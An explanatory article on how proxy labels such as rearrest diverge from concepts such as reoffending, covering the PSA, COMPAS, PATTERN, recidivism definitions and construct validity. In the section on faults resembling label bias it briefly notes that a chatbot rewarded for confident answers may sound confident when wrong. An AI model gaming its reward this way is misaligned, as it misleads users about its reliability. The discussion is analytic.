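# How Training Labels Come to Differ from the Concepts They Stand For

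## Concepts, labels and what a model is fitted to

Supervised machine learning fits a statistical model to past cases with recorded outcomes, so that the model can estimate outcomes in new cases. The recorded outcome is called the label. It often stands in for a broader concept that nobody can record directly, such as whether a patient is ill or whether a released defendant goes on to commit a crime. When the label and the concept differ, the model learns to predict the label. Criminologists have long faced this problem because their measures of recidivism, the return to crime, give conflicting results. Developers of language models face a version of it because they train on records of which answer a person preferred.

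The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that many American courts consult when a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Its developer, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, promised in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that it would predict "the likelihood that an individual will commit a new crime" if released. For "new criminal activity", the tool adds up points for seven facts about the defendant, to a maximum of 13. A charge already pending adds three points, being 22 or younger adds two, and a prior misdemeanor conviction adds one. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanor conviction gets six points, which the conversion table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) turns into a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

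That 4 forecasts "new criminal activity", which is narrower than a new crime. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) defines it as an arrest, on a charge that could carry jail or prison time, for an offense allegedly committed during release. The outcome is therefore "no" if a defendant commits a burglary that nobody traces to them, and "yes" if they are arrested on a qualifying charge that prosecutors later drop. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires jurisdictions to keep the outcome definitions that researchers used when they created and validated the tool. Together, the two documents imply that the researchers built the scale on arrests. By May 2020 the scale's name had changed to "new criminal arrest", and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* now describes an estimate of whether people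 will "remain arrest-free".

### Terms and notation

The intended concept is what designers and users mean the model to predict or pursue. For the PSA of 2016, it was reoffending, which means committing a new crime whether or not anyone records it. In measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent attributes, the intended concept is called a construct. An operationalization is the rule that turns the concept into something a clerk can record, here "any arrest on a jailable charge during pretrial release". The resulting entry is the proxy label, which stands in for the concept in the model's training data.

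*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) uses Y* for reoffence, Y for rearrest and X for features such as age and criminal history. The same letters work for other subjects, with Y* as the concept and Y as the label. A risk score is then an estimate of E[Y|X], the expected value of Y given X. For a yes-or-no label such as rearrest, this is the share of people with the same features who have a rearrest on record.

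A model trained to minimise squared error moves towards E[Y|X]. For any group of people with identical features, the single number with the smallest average squared distance from their labels is the mean of those labels. Y* does not enter the calculation. More data and a more flexible model bring the estimate closer to E[Y|X], but they make it a better estimate of E[Y*|X] only to the extent that the two agree.

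### Four premises

The claim that a label has taken a concept's place rests on four premises:

1. Designers and users have a concept Y* in mind.
2. The label Y differs from Y* systematically.
3. The model fits Y, including where Y and Y* part.
4. Users read the model's output as a statement about Y*.

When all four premises hold, the result is substitution, in which the model predicts the label even where it differs from the concept, while people treat the model's output as if it represented the concept. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

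Statements of purpose usually establish what the concept is, but not whether it has a definite value in each case. Reoffending does, since a person either committed the burglary or did not, but whether a comment is "toxic" may depend on who reads it. Repeated labelling of the same items can provide evidence about this. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model both the case where every item has a single true label, which annotators get right or wrong, and the case where the truth differs between annotators. They also supply a diagnostic for judging which model suits a given task. Where the truth differs between annotators, there is no single Y* against which to judge the label, and the designer has to say whose judgement counts.

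Showing that a label differs from its concept requires a second source of information about the concept. For drug crime, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. In 2020 they thought, on what they called limited evidence, that differential enforcement mattered little for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), an analysis of police incident records, weakened the case for that view. It found that the probability of arrest for a violent offense varied with the area, the characteristics of the crime and the race of victims and offenders, so arrests were not a random sample of offenses.

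Because training fits a model to its label, adding information can improve its predictions of the label while worsening its predictions of the concept. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulated a population in which arrests depend both on behaviour and on how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood. They trained one model on past arrests alone and another on past arrests plus neighbourhood. Adding neighbourhood always improved the forecast of future arrests, but it worsened the forecast of future behaviour when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour.

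If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer offenses there to build up the same record. The larger model still gives that person the higher score, which is correct as a prediction of arrests. Because the behaviour is simulated, the exercise shows that this reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

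Documents are the easiest evidence to find of how people read scores. Ferguson, De La Cerda and Guerin (2020), in *Failure to Appear and New Criminal Activity*, wrote that the PSA in a New Mexico county estimates whether a defendant will "commit a new crime". In Vermont, Joy (2023), in *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment*, still described the scale as a measure of the risk of "engaging in new criminal activity", some years after it was renamed. Specialists write this way too. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, say that pretrial tools aim to predict failure to appear or "committing a new crime". "Aim to" might describe the tools' purpose rather than their output, but a reader could easily miss the difference.

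Interviews and experiments could reveal what a judge believes on seeing a score of 4, which such phrases do not. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ground(less) Truth* that human decision-makers commonly reason about the broader concept, while models are trained to predict the label at hand. They reviewed earlier experiments on people working with predictive models and found that only a small fraction had examined factors related to this mismatch. This premise is the least tested of the four and the one a developer can most easily remove, by calling an arrest forecast an arrest forecast and making sure that courts do the same.

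### Faults that resemble label bias

Label bias is a systematic difference between label and concept that varies with the person or case. Among people with the same value of the concept, Y*, the chance that the label, Y, is wrong still depends on who they are. For example, two people sell the same drugs, but police arrest only the one who stands on a heavily patrolled corner. Other faults also cause poor predictions but need different remedies.

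Random label noise falls on everyone alike, as when a clerk now and then ticks the wrong box. If such slips flip a fraction r of yes-or-no labels, whoever they belong to, the model learns

r + (1 − 2r) · E[Y*|X]

in place of E[Y*|X]. With r at 5%, a true risk of 10% comes out as 14% and a true risk of 80% as 77%. The numbers shrink towards the middle, but everybody stays in the right order. Label bias can change the order. Human labelling tends to mix the two: Chew and colleagues divide annotators' errors into those that come from hard items, those that come from an annotator's stable habits, and momentary lapses. Only the lapses behave like the clerk's slips.

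Missing outcomes are a separate problem from wrong labels. If a judge keeps a man in jail until trial, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. He has no label, unless the database lists him as "no arrest", which turns the gap into an error. Guerdan and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and count both it and mismeasurement as "target variable bias". Fogliato and colleagues use the same phrase only for a discrepancy between Y and Y* that differs across groups. The narrower usage is more helpful for choosing a remedy, because missing outcomes require information about people who are absent from the data, whereas label bias requires a better measure of people who are already in it.

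A model can also learn a shortcut from correct labels. For example, a screening tool for depression trained on careful diagnoses might mostly detect chronic pain, because the two often occur together. Testing it on correctly labelled patients who have pain without depression will reveal the fault. When the labels are biased, the equivalent test doesn't reveal the fault, because the test labels contain the same error as the training labels.

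The last case is a policy, which in machine learning is a rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise a score called the reward. A chatbot rewarded for confident answers may come to sound confident even when it is wrong. A predictor repeats its label's errors in whatever cases it is given, whereas training pushes a policy towards outputs whose reward is higher than they deserve. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a similar effect among people. School districts rated teachers by changes in pupils' test scores, after which schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test. The scores became poorer evidence of good teaching because so much depended on them.

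### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they built tests for traits that nobody can see. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained construct validity, an idea that a committee of the American Psychological Association had introduced a little earlier. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity concerns whether the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of that attribute. The question arises whenever no available criterion fully defines what is being measured.

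Their example starts with a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support the test as a forecast of sweating. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. This pattern favours anxiety. Similarly, a risk score's correlation with later arrests supports it as a forecast of arrests, but interpreting it as "risk of committing a crime" requires more evidence.

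The psychologist Anne Anastasi held that to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion is "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl replied that an inference from a whole pattern of correlations is more than that. They added that a criterion may be no more valid than the test, as when a psychiatrist rates a patient "rigid" partly for straightening a desk blotter. A measure can even become better than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt, and they now trust thermometers over touch. That change took independent support, including steady melting points and a physical theory of heat. A score fitted to arrests might in principle become a better guide to offending than the arrest record, but agreement with arrests could not demonstrate it.

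Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. Convergent validity is agreement between independent measures of the same concept. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not capture a concept it should be distinct from, so a test can fail by correlating too highly with something else. To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. In one 1930s data set on schoolchildren, scores reflected the method of measurement far more than the trait. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test.

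Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to machine learning, where they saw researchers routinely treating a construct and its operationalization as the same thing. They distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, including convergent and discriminant validity, content validity (whether the measure covers the whole concept) and consequential validity (what follows from using it), and they regard validity as a matter of degree. Their discussion of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, shows why measures need to be independent if their agreement is to count as evidence of validity. The COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years and also refers to "estimating the likelihood of reoffending". COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools built on arrests, but that agreement would be falsely reassuring because the tools share a method and any error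 that comes with it.

Others have since extended the framework. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade the output of other models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), which covers experiments on large models, ties validity to a particular causal question. A proxy outcome is acceptable if using it preserves that question, so the same label can be suitable for one purpose but not another. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. A model must predict acceptable proxies for the concept better than it predicts an outcome it should not track, such as race. The test does not require any record of Y*, but it relies on the chosen proxies. If they all come from arrest records, a model can pass even though it predicts arrest instead of the concept.

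## How definitions of recidivism diverge

Researchers measure recidivism in many ways. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics builds its measures from a starting event such as release from prison, a later event that counts as failure, and a follow-up window in which that later event must occur. Researchers also have to decide which states' records to search, whether breaking the rules of supervision counts as failure, and whether to count people or releases. Each decision changes who is labeled a recidivist.

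Suppose a man leaves a Pennsylvania prison on parole, serving the rest of his sentence under supervision in the community. Ten months later, police in Ohio arrest him for shoplifting, but the prosecutor drops the charge. Twenty months after his release, he goes back to prison for missing two appointments with his parole officer. He gets out again and, four years after his original release, pleads guilty to burglary.

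He counts as a recidivist on a one-year rearrest measure only if the researchers have Ohio's records. On a reconviction measure, he counts as one at five years but not at three. Whether he counts as having returned to prison within three years depends on how the researchers treat missed appointments.

### Which event counts

In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021), Durose and Antenangeli applied several definitions of recidivism to the same group of people. They sampled about 92,000 of the 408,300 people who left prison in those states after a sentence of a year or more. They used fingerprint-based identification numbers to link each prison record to the person's rap sheet, the record of arrests and prosecutions that states and the FBI keep. The percentages below come from *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a National Academies committee's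 review of how to measure success after prison.

| Group | Arrested, 1 year | Convicted, 1 year | Back in prison, 1 year | Arrested, 5 years | Convicted, 5 years | Back in prison, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36.8 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 45.8 |
| White | 35.1 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Black | 37.8 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 74.0 | 56.7 | 48.0 |
| Hispanic | 38.9 | 24.3 | 19.3 | 66.9 | 51.7 | 42.3 |
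| Men | 37.7 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 71.7 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| Women | 29.6 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 63.1 | 46.5 | 34.0 |

The recidivism rate of this cohort is therefore 20% or 71%, depending on the column. The columns cover different sets of states, with conviction figures from 31 of the 34 states and return-to-prison figures from only 21, according to the introduction quoted in LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021).

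Gaps in the records also affect the columns unequally. State repositories lack the final outcome of about 30% of arrests, and even the best-reporting states lack it for 20%, so some people who were convicted appear only to have been arrested. The arrest column, like the PSA's label, includes arrests on charges that prosecutors later dropped.

A 2014 report on an earlier cohort, Durose, Cooper and Snyder's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, divides the path from arrest to prison into more steps. It found that 76.6% of those released were arrested within five years. An arrest led to a court case for 60.0% of those released, a conviction for 55.4%, a jail or prison sentence for 44.9%, and a prison sentence for 28.2%. The percentages shrink because each event normally requires the one before it.

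Return to prison does not fit this sequence. Its five-year rate was 55.1%, almost twice the rate for new prison sentences, because it also includes people who went back without a new conviction. The exact difference is uncertain because the return figure covers 23 states and the sentence figure covers 29, but the rates clearly differ widely, even though both measures sound like "went back to prison".

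### When the clock starts and stops

A longer follow-up window can only raise the recidivism rate. The National Institute of Justice's *Measuring Recidivism* (2008), a web page that now includes later figures, gives rearrest rates for the 2005 cohort of 68% at three years, 79% at six and 83% at nine. Most of the rise comes early. Durose and colleagues found that 43.4% of the cohort were arrested in the first year. Among people not yet rearrested at the start of each year, 28.5% were arrested in the second year and 13.3% in the fifth.

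Three years has become a customary window for measuring recidivism, which the National Academies describe as a compromise between getting results soon and waiting for the recidivism curve to flatten. Of the people with no arrest in the first three years, 47% were arrested in the next six, and all of them would be labeled successes under a three-year window.

A one-year reconviction measure also has to specify whether it uses the date of the offence or of the conviction, since a burglary in month 11 may not lead to a conviction until month 20. The Wisconsin Criminal Justice Coordinating Council's *Framework for Defining and Measuring Recidivism* (2022) recommends the offence date where possible. Researchers who use that date must then set a second window for how long to wait for the courts.

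Mohn and Crowo (2026), in *Tilbakefall etter ilagt straffereaksjon* ("Recidivism after a criminal sanction"), measured how the recidivism rate depends on how long researchers wait for new offences to lead to a sanction. For Statistics Norway, they followed 59,464 people who received a criminal sanction in 2019 and counted those who committed a new offence within a year. An offence counted only if it led to another sanction in the police register before a cut-off date. With a cut-off two years after the original sanction, 14% counted as reoffenders, and with a cut-off after five years, 16% did. For more serious offences, mostly those with a maximum penalty above one year in prison, the rate rose from 5% to 7%. The longer wait increased the number of people counted by 15% overall and by 30% for serious offences. A short wait therefore misses a larger share of serious reoffending, because those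 cases take longer to reach a verdict.

The starting event affects how much opportunity people have to offend. Mohn and Crowo began follow-up at the sanction and did not subtract time in prison, so someone who spent the whole year in prison could count as a success. Starting at release avoids this, although people may still die or return to custody during follow-up. In the 2005 cohort, 1,595 of the 70,878 people sampled died within five years, and criminal records showed fewer than a tenth of those deaths. The Bureau found the rest in Social Security files and excluded everyone who had died.

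Measured recidivism also depends on how closely people are supervised after release. The National Institute of Justice warns that analysts tend to assume everyone in a study faces the same risk of rearrest. If one programme releases people to close supervision with drug tests and another does not, the first group may show more recidivism even when the two groups behave alike.

### Technical violations

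A technical violation is a breach of the conditions of supervision, such as a missed appointment, that can return a person to prison without a new conviction. Committing a crime also breaches the conditions of parole, so when a parolee commits a burglary, the authorities can send him back for the breach without waiting for a new conviction. The prison's records may then show a technical violation, even though the name suggests that no crime took place.

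The National Academies discuss two studies that give an idea of how often this happens. Grattet, Petersilia and Lin (2008) examined more than 265,000 violations recorded in California in 2003–04. In 65% of them, the alleged behaviour broke the state's penal code, and the rest were noncriminal. Serious offences such as robbery, rape and first-degree burglary made up a tenth of the criminal violations. Pfaff (2015) used a 2004 survey of people in state prisons. Of those held on a technical violation, 68.3% reported that their return had followed an arrest for a new crime.

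The two results are close, but they measure different things. Grattet and colleagues counted violations in one state, and Pfaff counted prisoners at a single time. A survey of prisoners overrepresents people with long stays. If violators who have committed a new crime stay longer, the survey overstates how common new crimes are among people entering prison. Neither study shows that the crimes took place, since one relies on allegations and the other on arrests. Even so, the results rule out treating technical violations as mostly missed appointments and failed drug tests.

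Researchers misclassify some people whichever rule they choose. If they count every return to prison as recidivism, they include some people who only missed a parole appointment. If they count only returns with a new sentence, they leave out people who committed a burglary but were sent back by having their parole revoked. The usual prison data do not separate these two kinds of revocation.

Rearrest rates also mix new crimes with probation and parole violations. Durose and colleagues report that when police arrest a parolee for burglary, some agencies record a burglary, some a parole violation and some both. In the 2005 cohort, 25.3% of people had at least one arrest for a probation or parole violation, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics counted these among arrests for "a new crime". Removing these arrests would lower the rearrest rate by less than 25 percentage points, because some of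 these people will also have had other arrests.

The number of technical violations also depends on the people who enforce the rules. Rudes (2012) studied a California reform that discouraged parole officers from using technical violations except in the worst cases. Officers who opposed it worked with police, strengthened their paperwork and piled up charges so that revocations would still go through. Such tactics can raise the rate of return to prison even if parolees' behavior does not change.

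### Which records, and people or releases

A state that searches only its own files misses arrests elsewhere. Within five years of release, about 11% of both the 2005 and the 2012 cohorts were arrested outside the state that released them. Ignoring those arrests would lower the rearrest rate by less than 11 points if some of these people were also arrested in-state. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Multistate Criminal History Patterns of Prisoners Released in 30 States* (2015) found that the share with an out-of-state arrest ranged from 6% to 26% across states, with a median of 14%. If each state used only its own records, a state whose former prisoners often move away could therefore look more successful than one whose former prisoners stay.

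National borders have a similar effect. Mohn and Crowo found a three-year recidivism rate of 30% among people resident in Norway and 10% among non-residents. Offences that non-residents commit after going home do not enter the Norwegian register, so the low figure is weak evidence of how often they reoffend. Including non-residents reduced the overall rate to 28%.

The choice between counting people and counting releases has a larger effect. The Bureau studies everyone who leaves prison in a given year. This over-represents people who go in and out repeatedly, because they are more likely to be released in any one year.

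A recidivism rate can validly be calculated per release or per person, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose that, out of 100 people followed for a decade, 80 leave prison once and never go back. The other 20 leave five times each, returning after each of the first four releases. Of the group's 180 releases, 80 (44%) are followed by a return, but only 20% of the people ever go back.

Rhodes and colleagues (2014) compared the two methods using prison records, and the National Academies summarise their results for 17 states. Among people released in a given year (the release-based sample), 39% on average were back in prison within three years and 46% within five. Among everyone who had been in prison during the 12-year period (the person-based sample), 23% were back within three years and 27% within five. About half of the release-based sample did not return during the 12 years, compared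 with 68% of the person-based sample.

Counting each person only once within a cohort, as the Wisconsin framework advises, does not correct this, because someone who leaves prison in 2005, 2007 and 2009 still has three chances to enter a yearly cohort, while someone who leaves once has one. The Bureau already counts people this way, using each person's first release of the year.

A release cohort suits a prison system that wants to know how many of the people it releases this year will return. It does not describe everyone who has ever been in prison, though people often use it that way. The National Academies cite an article in the *Harvard Political Review* that applied the Bureau's rates to all former prisoners, and a federal public health programme, *Healthy People 2020*, that applied them to people leaving jails as well. Jails hold many people who are awaiting trial or serving short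 sentences, and the Bureau's cohorts exclude anyone with a sentence under a year.

### When the definition changes the comparison

If every definition raised or lowered all rates by the same proportion, people could use any of them to compare groups. Large differences between groups often do appear under every definition. In the 2012 cohort, men had higher rates than women on all three events at both one and five years, and people aged 24 or younger at release had higher rates than those over 40.

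When the difference between two groups is small, the choice of event or follow-up period can determine which group has the higher recidivism rate. One year after release, Hispanic people were more likely than White people to have a new arrest, at 38.9% against 35.1%, but slightly less likely to be back in prison, at 19.3% against 20.1%. By three years the arrest rates were almost equal, and by five years White people were more likely to have a new arrest, at 69.5% against 66.9%.

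The one-year difference in returns to prison is less than a percentage point and comes from fewer states than the arrest figures, so it may partly reflect which states supplied data. The reversal in arrests does not have this problem, because both figures cover the same people in the same 34 states. Its cause is unclear. For instance, a group whose members left the country more often would have fewer arrests in later years even if they behaved no better.

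Black and White people had the same one-year rate of return to prison, 20.1%, although the arrest rate was 2.7 percentage points higher for Black people. The contrast between measures is starkest for people of Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander origin, who made up 0.7% of the cohort. At one year, their arrest rate was higher than that of White people (38.0% against 35.1%), but their conviction rate was much lower (14.8% against 21.7%). More of their arrests may have been unfounded, courts may have treated them differently, or they may have lived in places where a smaller share of all arrests leads to conviction. The three rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

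Trends over time are just as sensitive to how arrests are recorded. Durose and colleagues compared people released in 1994 and 2005 in the 12 states that took part in both studies. After they adjusted for differences in age, sex, race and offence, the three-year rearrest rate was 66.9% for the 1994 group and 71.6% for the 2005 group. But between those years states had computerised their paper files, improved their fingerprinting and begun to report more minor offences, so the later rap sheets were probably more complete.

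To test this, the researchers looked only at arrests for violent crimes, which both sets of records were likely to contain. The rate was 21.3% for the earlier cohort and 21.8% for the later one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The apparent rise may therefore have come largely from better record-keeping, although they could not rule out a real increase in minor offending. They advised against comparing their overall rates with those in earlier reports.

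Between the 2005 and 2012 cohorts, the five-year recidivism rate fell by 9.3 percentage points when measured by return to prison, 5.8 by arrest and only 1.0 by conviction. Different groups of states supplied these figures, so they don't reliably measure the true trend. But a reader who saw only one of the three measures could conclude that recidivism had dropped sharply or that it had barely changed, depending on the measure.

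The definition of recidivism can determine whether prison appears to cause it. Harding and colleagues (2017) found that sending someone to prison had no effect on later convictions but increased later imprisonment. They traced the difference to technical violations, which are breaches of parole rules. Had they measured only reimprisonment, they might have concluded that prison makes people commit more crime.

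### From 9% to 53% in Norway

Comparisons between American states mix the effect of a definition with differences between the states' records. Norway's national registers allow a cleaner test. Andersen and Skardhamar (2017), in *Pick a Number*, used them to follow people charged with an offence, people convicted of one and people released from prison. For each group, they counted new charges, new convictions and new prison sentences over periods of different lengths. The resulting recidivism rates ran from 9% to 53%.

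For any one sample, the recidivism rate should be highest when recidivism is defined as a new charge within the longest window, and lowest when it is defined as a new prison sentence within the shortest. This is because a prison sentence requires a conviction, a conviction requires a charge, and a longer window can only add events.

Mohn and Crowo's newer data show roughly how much each choice affects the recidivism rate. Their baseline counts any offence within a one-year window and allows two more years for the courts to finish, which gives a rate of 15%.

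| Choice | Recidivism rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline: any offence, one-year window, all sanctions | 15% |
| Only more serious offences | 6% |
| Three-year window | 28% |
| Only people whose sanction was an out-of-court fine | 13% |
| Only people who received an immediate prison sentence and no other sanction | 23% |

The seriousness of the offence and the length of the window have the largest effects here, each changing the rate by a factor of about two. The choice of sample has the next largest effect. How long the researchers wait for the courts changes the rate by only one or two points. These figures come from a later period and slightly different events, so they can't show exactly how much each choice contributed to the earlier range, but they suggest that it results from several choices combined.

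The Nordic countries have a reputation for mild punishment and low recidivism. *Pick a Number* notes that its results could support that reputation or debunk it. Invalid comparisons of published recidivism rates can lead to either conclusion. Comparing Norway's 9% with the American five-year arrest rate of 70.8% would suggest an enormous success, while comparing Norway's 53% with the American return-to-prison rate of 45.8% would suggest that Norway does worse.

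### How agencies come to choose a definition

The criminologist Michael Maltz complained in 1984 that researchers defined recidivism in ad hoc ways, without fully considering the meaning of what they measured. In one of his examples, some jurisdictions counted people as recidivists if they had been out of contact with their supervising officer for six months, while others counted them only if their absence sent them back to prison. He also insisted that anyone counting arrests that led to conviction must check that a conviction is on record.

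Das and Butts (2026), in *Recidivism*, a review of current practice, find that agencies still have no universal standard and tend to track whatever data they can readily get. Police track rearrests, probation offices track revocations, and prison administrators track readmissions. Das and Butts cite a 2022 count by the Council of State Governments in which 32 of the 50 states reported actual returns to prison as a key measure, and 29 included revocations that could lead to prison.

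These choices have practical reasons. A prison system planning for beds needs to know how many people will return for any reason, so it is right to count readmissions. The same number can be misleading when someone uses it to judge whether a rehabilitation programme reduced crime. Das and Butts argue that relying on recidivism in this way undervalues programmes that serve high-risk people and heavily policed communities, because their clients are more likely to have new contact with the justice system.

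The National Academies similarly described the common measures as giving an "incomplete and often inaccurate and misleading" picture of people's success after prison. Their committee saw value in using several measures together, as Harding and colleagues did, and did not ask everyone to define recidivism by the same event. It was more concerned that agencies use the same term for different data. For example, two states may both publish "returns to prison for technical violations" when only one of them can distinguish a missed appointment from a new burglary.

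Some agencies now publish several recidivism rates. Pennsylvania reports both rearrest and reincarceration, while Minnesota separates felony reconvictions from returns to custody. The Wisconsin Criminal Justice Coordinating Council says "you can only count what you can count" and asks analysts to write down the starting point, the cohort, the event and the follow-up period. Analysts should also state whether they included arrests in other states, misdemeanours and technical violations.

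## How risk assessment tools choose a definition

Developers of risk assessment tools also have to pick an event, a starting point and a follow-up window, and a statistical model then learns to predict what they picked. Courts, prisons and probation offices in several American states use COMPAS, a commercial tool. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN to score the people in its custody, and prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes another label, which journalists built in 2016 to test COMPAS.

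| Label | Event that counts | Clock starts at | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, general scale | Any arrest for a misdemeanor or felony | Intake assessment | 2 years |
| ProPublica's test of COMPAS | New offence leading to a jail booking | COMPAS screening | 2 years |
| PATTERN, general scale | Any arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or any return to federal custody | Release from federal prison | 3 years |
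| PATTERN, violent scale | Arrest for an act of violence | Release from federal prison | 3 years |
| RisCanvi | New crime for which the person enters prison to serve a sentence | Release from prison | 5 years |

The man described earlier, who left a Pennsylvania prison, was arrested for shoplifting after ten months, returned to prison for missed appointments after twenty, and pleaded guilty to burglary after four years. By the COMPAS definition, he is a recidivist at ten months, even though the prosecutor dropped the charge. If he had left a federal prison, the arrest and the return to prison would each count on PATTERN's general scale, but none of the three events would count on its violent scale. Under RisCanvi's definition, only the burglary could count, and only if he went to prison for it.

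### COMPAS and the label built to test it

Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers for agencies interested in the tool, defines the outcome for the general scale as any arrest within two years of the intake assessment. Northpointe, which created COMPAS, developed the scale on people starting probation and people awaiting sentence. It fitted a separate violent scale to offences against persons, with follow-up times of one to four years.

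Northpointe has described the outcome differently elsewhere. In a 2009 validation study it counted "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing", which would leave out an arrest that prosecutors never took up. Its 2015 guide for practitioners says that the outcome originally used to build the scale was "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years, whereas its 2012 document called that same outcome an arrest.

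This loose wording makes mistakes easy. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) attribute the 2009 definition to ProPublica, which was quoting Northpointe. They also say in one place that misdemeanor arrests do not count and in another that they do.

Agencies use versions of COMPAS that predict different outcomes, so the outcome cannot be identified from the product's name alone. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) describes a scale that predicts rearrest for any felony or misdemeanor over two years. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) includes a scale for the likelihood of arrest for a violent felony within three years.

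ProPublica's reporters obtained COMPAS scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They then searched the county's court records up to April 1, 2016 for new charges, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. They interpreted Northpointe's 2009 definition of recidivism as a new offence that led to a jail booking. They did not count traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing court hearings, or charges for crimes committed before the screening.

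Comparing COMPAS scores with this label is therefore an imperfect test of whether COMPAS predicts what Northpointe built it to predict. The reporters had to reconstruct the outcome from public records, and they applied it to defendants awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed the scale on a different group.

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) identifies further problems with the data, including that the two-year window continues after a defendant's case has closed. If a court acquits a woman four months after her screening and police arrest her for something else a year later, she counts as a recidivist, although a judge deciding whether to release her before trial had no reason to consider what she might do after her case closed. The window would suit a different question, about her behaviour over the full two years.

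Bao and colleagues also note that ProPublica followed people with and without a new arrest for different lengths of time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced this to an error in how the reporters assembled the file. The county had screened people until the end of 2014, but the court records stopped at the start of April 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed such people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one.

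Suppose two men were screened on the same day in November 2014, and police arrested one of them again in January. The file includes him as a recidivist but omits the other man, who was not arrested again before the records ended. Barenstein found 998 recidivists who should not have been in the file. Removing them leaves 2,253 recidivists among 6,216 people and lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

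The error was in who entered the sample, not in the labels, since each of those 998 people did have a new arrest within two years. After the correction, the share of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest falls from 61% to 52%. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without a new arrest who had received such a score, does not change, because the error added only people with a new arrest. The false negative rate barely changes, because the added people had scores similar to those of the other recidivists. ProPublica's finding that these error rates differed by race therefore still holds.

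The correction matters more for anyone who trains a model on the file, as many machine learning researchers have, because a model trained on the uncorrected data would overestimate the rate of rearrest. Even Northpointe's researchers missed the error when they used ProPublica's data to answer its criticisms.

### PATTERN

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress required the federal prison system to adopt a risk and needs assessment. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines general recidivism as any return to federal custody, or any rearrest, within three years of release. Drunk driving counts, but other traffic offences do not. Violent recidivism is a rearrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or another violent offence. ProPublica's list of violent crimes, which it took from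 the FBI, had no weapons category. Of 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019, 44.8% met the general definition within three years and 17.2% met the violent one.

The general label counts any return to custody, so it includes people who went back only for a technical violation. As Bao and colleagues point out for parole and probation, police can't arrest someone who is already back in prison for breaking the rules. If only arrests counted, a person who returned after three months for missed appointments might therefore be recorded as a success. The federal definition avoids that mistake by recording the person as a failure, which may be equally wrong if the concept is committing a crime. A developer could instead end follow-up on the day of return, as ProPublica did in one analysis by leaving out time in custody.

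The choice of definition can affect when prisoners are released. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programmes, and those with a minimum or low risk level on both PATTERN scales can earn another five. Someone with a high chance of returning for a technical violation can therefore miss out on the extra five days, even if they are unlikely to commit a crime.

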